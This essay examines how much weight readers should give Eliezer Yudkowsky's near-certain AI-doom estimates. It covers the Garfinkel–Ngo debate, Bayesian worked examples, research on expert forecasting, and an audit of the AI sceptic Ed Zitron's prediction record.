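A reader defers to Yudkowsky when she moves her estimate towards his because he holds it, separately from how far his arguments persuade her. Everyone has to defer to some extent, since few people can spend years studying AI risk and the opinion of someone who has is evidence. The dispute is about how strong that evidence is when he has no scored record and predicts that almost everyone will die.

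### Garfinkel's case for equal weight

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He sees obvious reasons to give them more, since Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject longer than anyone and developed many of the original arguments. But he thinks Yudkowsky's mixed informal record and habit of stating dramatic views with too much confidence at least cancel out those reasons.

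In 2022 Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. But he feared that a community convinced it would soon die would neglect other dangers, make its members anxious and look like a cult to outsiders.

Garfinkel decided to write after Yudkowsky published an April 2022 essay, known as "Death with Dignity", that treated humanity's survival as practically hopeless. The essay caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments, so Garfinkel concluded that people were reacting to Yudkowsky's belief itself. That is plausible, though some readers may have accepted the arguments years earlier and been shaken to learn that Yudkowsky had given up.

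After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel conceded that he had done little to weigh the reasons on each side, and that it would be fair to call his main thesis under-supported. He said he should have either defended it properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. This matters because "no more weight than others" compares Yudkowsky with other people, and Garfinkel had looked for mistakes only in Yudkowsky's past.

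### Is a pioneer more reliable?

Yudkowsky worried about AI long before most people did, and many of them have since moved towards his view. Garfinkel replied that being first with an idea doesn't make someone reliable about it. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true, and the same goes for the physicist who invented the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

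There are even some reasons to trust a pioneer less. He may be attached to his theory, or he may have reached it early because he is overconfident and didn't wait for enough evidence. People who resisted the idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who publicly dismissed AI risk, came to take it seriously and then wrote an analysis of his earlier mistake. Garfinkel would still give pioneers somewhat more weight than other people, all else being equal.

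He also separates accuracy from influence. Suppose Yudkowsky had written the same essays but never published them, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would have had no influence, but his opinions would be just as trustworthy. This thought experiment is a good answer to people who cite the founding of LessWrong as a forecasting success. Yudkowsky's early belief that AI would matter enormously counts in his favour because it was right, but it is much weaker support for his belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, which nobody has been able to check.

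### A reader at 10% hears someone say 99%

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and an adviser tells her it is 99%. How far she should move depends on how likely he was to say this if the danger is real, and how likely he was to say it if it isn't. If he would say it in 90% of the worlds where it is true and 60% of those where it is false, her new probability is

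(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

Someone who often sounds the alarm should therefore hardly move her, even if he nearly always sounds it when the danger is real. The result changes a great deal with his rate of false alarms:

| Says 99% if the danger is real | Says 99% if it is not | Strength of the evidence | Reader moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 14% |
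| 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 to 1 | 99% |

To adopt his 99% as her own, she would have to believe that he would make this claim in only one in a thousand of the worlds where the danger isn't real. Very few people have earned that much trust on any subject, let alone on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

A thinker's record helps us estimate how often his warnings are false alarms, so Yudkowsky's mistaken fear of nanotechnology is more relevant than his other early errors. Garfinkel stresses how closely that fear resembles Yudkowsky's present view of AI. One false alarm from when Yudkowsky was about twenty can't establish a rate, but it makes a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand very hard to believe.

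A scored record could also test the 99% directly. Suppose the adviser had made 32 unrelated forecasts at 99% and all of them had come true. That result would be about 20 times as likely if he is right 99% of the time on such forecasts as if he is right 90% of the time. A single miss, however, would be 10 times as likely if he is right 90% of the time. Without such a record, an outsider can't tell whether his 99% forecasts come true 99%, 90% or 50% of the time.

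All of this concerns how much weight to give the adviser's opinion alone. If the reader studies his arguments and finds them convincing, she may reasonably move much further toward his view. She should then give his opinion little additional weight, because he holds it for largely the same reasons.

### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo called the equal-weight thesis "transparently false" in a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The version he quoted was broader than the current one and covered anyone who "seems smart" and had spent a "reasonable" amount of time on AI risk. Ngo considers Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argues that people who break new ground should be expected to have a mixed record, and that most others have avoided one only because they have never made big claims.

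He also thinks that, because the arguments for AI risk are now familiar, people underestimate how hard they were to invent and how many foolish things they would have said themselves in Yudkowsky's position.

Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he would correct for this and keep listening. He thinks deference is most useful for deciding which ideas and arguments to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine them all, and he cares less about the exact probability.

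Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker but denied that people should therefore give his probabilities unusual weight. He added that by 2022 people in their community no longer needed persuading to take AI risk seriously, and that the open question was whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%. If that is the question, Garfinkel has the better argument. Original thinkers may have to be wrong more often than cautious ones, but their errors still make their probabilities less reliable.

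Ngo has the better argument about what to read. Readers can check the quality of an argument once they see it, so a source who produces many bad ideas and a few excellent ones is still worth following. They can't check a bare probability in the same way.

### When the exact number matters

Ngo tried to show how little the number affects a funder's decision. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the few claims on which his research depends, while Ngo gives them 10%. A funder might halve Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, give the result 30% of the weight, and give the rest to Ngo:

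0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This is about twice what the funder would get by listening to Ngo alone. Ngo thinks that in a field as uncertain as AI alignment, a factor of two should very rarely change a funder's decision from no to yes.

Rohin Shah disagreed, because the choice of whom to believe can change the value of an action by far more than a factor of two. One of his examples was work on preventing pandemics that could end humanity, which achieves its purpose only if AI doesn't kill everyone. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%, which would mean the work matters in one world out of 10,000. Shah's estimate was under 50%, which would mean it matters in more than half. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was around 95%, but the work would then still matter in only one world in twenty.

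Ngo's correction for overconfidence also has a larger effect on this kind of decision than he suggests. Halving a 90% chance of doom raises the chance of survival from 10% to 55%, which makes the pandemic work five and a half times as valuable. Halving a 99% chance would make it about fifty times as valuable. The difference between 45% and 90% therefore matters to somebody dividing money between AI and other dangers, even though a researcher looking for ideas can ignore it.

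### Taking advice instead of probabilities

Ngo developed his view in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, published on 13 July 2022, less than a month after Garfinkel's post. He uses "worldview" to mean a person's connected set of beliefs about a subject. The usual way to defer is to judge how accurate each worldview has been, average their probabilities using those judgements as weights, and act on the result.

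Averaging question by question can combine beliefs that don't belong together. For example, a funder might adopt Yudkowsky's estimate of how important AI is but someone else's estimate of how much money can help. Yudkowsky doubts that money alone can achieve much, so the combination could lead to a spending plan that neither adviser would recommend.

Ngo proposes deferring to people's advice instead. The decision-maker gives each worldview a weight, works out which policy it implies, and looks for a compromise that follows each one on the matters its holders care about most. In the comments under Garfinkel's post, Ngo gave an example in which courses for promising new researchers would spend some time on Yudkowsky's worldview, but funders would not redirect all the money for pandemic prevention because of it.

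On this approach, a record of accurate predictions is only a rough guide to whether somebody gives good advice. Ngo imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI because he thinks everything is predetermined and individuals can't change the future. This Kurzweil might forecast very well and still give useless advice. Ngo thinks Yudkowsky's main advice was to start technical work on AI safety early, and that this advice has held up well.

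This is a sensible way to run a fund, which can support several approaches at once. But Ngo admitted that nobody knows how the worldviews should negotiate, and that the problem may have no solution. Someone also has to choose the weights, which means answering Garfinkel's question about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves. The answer still matters because, as Shah pointed out, cutting a worldview's weight from 50% to 30% takes a fifth of the whole budget away from it. The approach is also harder for individuals, who can't give 30% of a career to each of several worldviews.

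### What can an outsider check?

Philosophers studied this problem before anyone applied it to Yudkowsky. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she doesn't know enough to judge the subject herself. He discussed five kinds of evidence, which apply to Yudkowsky roughly as follows:

| Goldman's evidence | What an outsider finds |
|---|---|
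| The experts' arguments, and how well each answers the other | Yudkowsky has published a great deal, but a beginner will struggle to judge it |
| Agreement from other experts | Many share his worry; his near-certainty is unusual |
| Assessments by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees | He is self-taught, but some leading researchers rate him highly |
| Interests and biases | His reputation and life's work depend on the danger being real |
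| Past record | Informal and mixed, with a few bets |

Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence for deciding whether to trust them. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. A few such successes give her a reason to trust the astronomer on matters she can't check. A prediction of human extinction can't give novices this kind of evidence about Yudkowsky, because nobody would be alive to check it, but predictions about next year's AI systems could.

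*Evaluating expertise*, a post on the Effective Altruism community's forums, suggests that when an expert's record is missing, people can look at how the expert reasons. It calls this a "clear box" model, in contrast to a "black box" model that considers only how often the expert was right. This can also help a reader judge how far someone's expertise extends beyond the subjects he has been tested on. But telling sound reasoning from reasoning that merely sounds good may take a good deal of expertise, and a novice who had it wouldn't need to defer.

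Fame is a poor guide to how well someone forecasts. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers about twenty years of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave more than 80,000 probabilities. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen. Experts whom the media often consulted were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

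Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field. Yudkowsky's confident, tightly connected theory of AI resembles the less successful style. But Tetlock studied forecasts of wars, elections and economies, and he acknowledged that people with one big idea are occasionally right about a dramatic change that everyone else misses. This gives Ngo some reason to value strong worldviews, but not to believe the probabilities attached to them.

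### Does asking for a record mean asking for permission?

Yudkowsky has long objected to people who check a person's standing before considering what he says. His dialogue "Hero Licensing" (2017) is set in 2010, when he was writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A character, Pat Modesto, is shocked that he thinks the book might become a great success, and keeps asking what entitles someone with no reputation as a novelist to think so. Yudkowsky's complaint is that Pat thinks people need a kind of licence before they may attempt something impressive, or even believe they could do it, and is not really estimating the book's chances.

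He is right that requiring a record before anyone tries anything would be a bad rule. Nobody could ever start, and some of the best work in AI safety came from people without credentials. But Jotto999 demands a record only from people who claim to forecast better than others.

Scored forecasting is also unusually open to outsiders. A Metaculus user with no degree or reputation can beat a professor, and both will see the result. People who resent having to earn status before being taken seriously should welcome this kind of test.

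The choice of example also helps Yudkowsky. The book had succeeded by 2017, so he could make Pat look foolish. If he had written the same dialogue about his 2001 plan to build a superhuman AI by about 2010, Pat's doubts would have looked wise. Readers need to know how often a person's bold beliefs come true, which they can't learn from one well-chosen success.

### When followers repeat the leader

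Zack Davis thinks deference to Yudkowsky has also damaged the community around him. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, he recalled finding Yudkowsky's arrogance charming and harmless in 2008, when Yudkowsky was right about almost everything Davis could check. By 2022, he thought the arrogance intimidated faithful students into deferring to Yudkowsky even when he was obviously wrong. Davis wanted well-regarded people in the community to challenge Yudkowsky openly, so that everyone else would remember to think for themselves.

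This was Davis's own impression, not a survey result. Yudkowsky has often warned people against deferring too much. Garfinkel acknowledges this and notes that Yudkowsky has explained his views at great length, which lets people judge them on their merits. Even so, Yudkowsky's remarks about the Metaculus forecasters may well have made disagreeing with him feel stupid.

Intimidation also makes agreement less informative. Suppose the reader who starts at 10% meets ten people who all expect a catastrophe, and each opinion is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1. Ten independent opinions would raise her probability to about 87%, but if nine of the people are repeating the tenth, her probability should rise only to 14%. Goldman similarly argued that a guru's followers add no evidence, however many there are, if they would believe whatever he told them.

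Real communities lie in between, because most people who agree with Yudkowsky have read at least some of the arguments. Garfinkel worried about "deference cascades", in which newcomers defer to people who have themselves deferred to Yudkowsky. Ngo saw a similar danger when experts adjust their public estimates towards everyone else's, because readers who average those estimates will count the same opinions several times. He suspected that Yudkowsky tends to state his unadjusted view, which makes him look less calibrated than colleagues but gives readers more independent information.

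It would help if speakers followed Eli Tyre's suggestion and distinguished between claims they think any reasonable person would accept after seeing the evidence and claims they believe for private reasons that may not convince others. Yudkowsky could have said that he read the evidence as pointing to an earlier date than Metaculus gave, without implying that everyone else had missed something obvious.

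Criticizing a thinker's record can also do social harm. Ngo thought Garfinkel's post would mainly lower Yudkowsky's status, and that people who share original ideas in public would suffer if critics could discredit them with a few chosen mistakes. Another commenter feared that people would stop pursuing speculative ideas if one failure meant nobody took their later arguments seriously. Critics can reduce this risk by explaining how they chose their examples and by keeping a person's arguments separate from that person's reliability as a forecaster. Garfinkel kept the two separate, but later regretted not explaining how he chose his examples.

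### The same test for a sceptic

Demands for a record should apply equally to people who say that AI is overrated. Ed Zitron, a technology commentator who runs a public relations firm, is among the most widely cited of them. In 2026, Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* reviewed his predictions and found that they were generally wrong, as was the reasoning behind them.

Luu, a programmer, asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking specifically for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it cited. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT seemed to have misread, that nobody could test, or that were bound to come true. For instance, Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, but Luu gave Zitron no credit because a company losing money that fast has to do one or the other.

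He examined one talk in detail. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that firms like Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Their revenues have since developed as follows:

| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
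| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Zitron supported the claim about Meta by citing an apparent fall in Facebook's user numbers. Luu traces this to an outside tracking firm whose figure was a low outlier, at a time when Meta's own numbers were generally rising.

Zitron was also wrong when he sounded most certain. He said Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu thinks some of Zitron's language implies a probability of at least 99.9999%, which would make the penalty for one miss about 20 bits. An insult can't be converted into a probability that precisely, and neither can Yudkowsky's tone. But even at 90%, the penalty would be 3.3 bits per miss, and Luu reports many misses.

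*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, a blog post about the audit, notes that the documented errors continue until November 2025. Most of the later predictions Luu saw either couldn't be tested or hadn't resolved. After Zitron explained that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", he gave fewer dates. Yudkowsky has different reasons for avoiding dates and has avoided them for longer, but his predictions are similarly hard for an outsider to test.

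Luu's audit is better evidence than Garfinkel's list because Luu tried not to select for failures. But ChatGPT may have found the most notorious predictions first, one tired person did all the judging, and Luu himself says his post almost certainly contains errors. He did give a good review to the programmer Steve Yegge, whose predictions were well reasoned and mostly pointed the right way even when the details were wrong.

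A reader can also apply the earlier calculation to Zitron. If he would say that AI has stopped improving whether or not it has, his saying so has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and should not change her view. His failures also don't make Yudkowsky right, since, as Luu remarks of sceptics and enthusiasts, one side's errors don't make the other any less wrong.

The audit also suggests why the public so often hears from overconfident people. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says the surest way to become popular is to take strong positions that leave no room for doubt, and that the attention then encourages people to take more of them. This would help explain Tetlock's finding about fame, and it applies equally to people who predict AI doom and people who call AI a scam.

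Even a published score needs checking. Kurzweil's admirers say that 86% of his predictions came true. Luu checked the same predictions in an earlier review of well-known futurists and found that 7% had come true.

### Whom to ask instead

Kokotajlo was right that outsiders can reasonably prefer Metaculus's forecast of when AGI will arrive to his or Yudkowsky's. He expected to beat Metaculus's typical forecast, but outsiders couldn't check what he knew about his own reasoning, whereas Metaculus's record is public.

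Metaculus is less helpful on whether AI will kill everyone. No crowd has a record on that question, and in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no link to beliefs about catastrophe. Someone who stops deferring to Yudkowsky therefore has no proven forecaster of extinction to defer to instead.

The problem is more general. David Manheim, in his review of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, wrote that almost none of the confidence people place in predictions, even in the rationalist community, comes from calibration data. He added that expertise or a good argument shouldn't be enough to accept a claim that forecasters implicitly dispute. Garfinkel's single-digit percentage estimate of the chance of catastrophe has no scored record behind it either, and he says he makes no claim about the quality of his own track record. Luu found that only a tiny fraction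 of people who make predictions 10 to 50 years ahead have any record to examine.

Garfinkel suggests in a footnote that a reader could give a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He admits that some of them deserve more weight than others, and that the average may be too high because people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to spend years studying it. The average is still a better starting point than one person's near-certainty. Yudkowsky belongs in that group and has given people good reason to read him. But if a newcomer puts the risk at 10% and knows only that Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, moving to somewhere between 14% and 25% seems about right. Any larger increase should come from his arguments.
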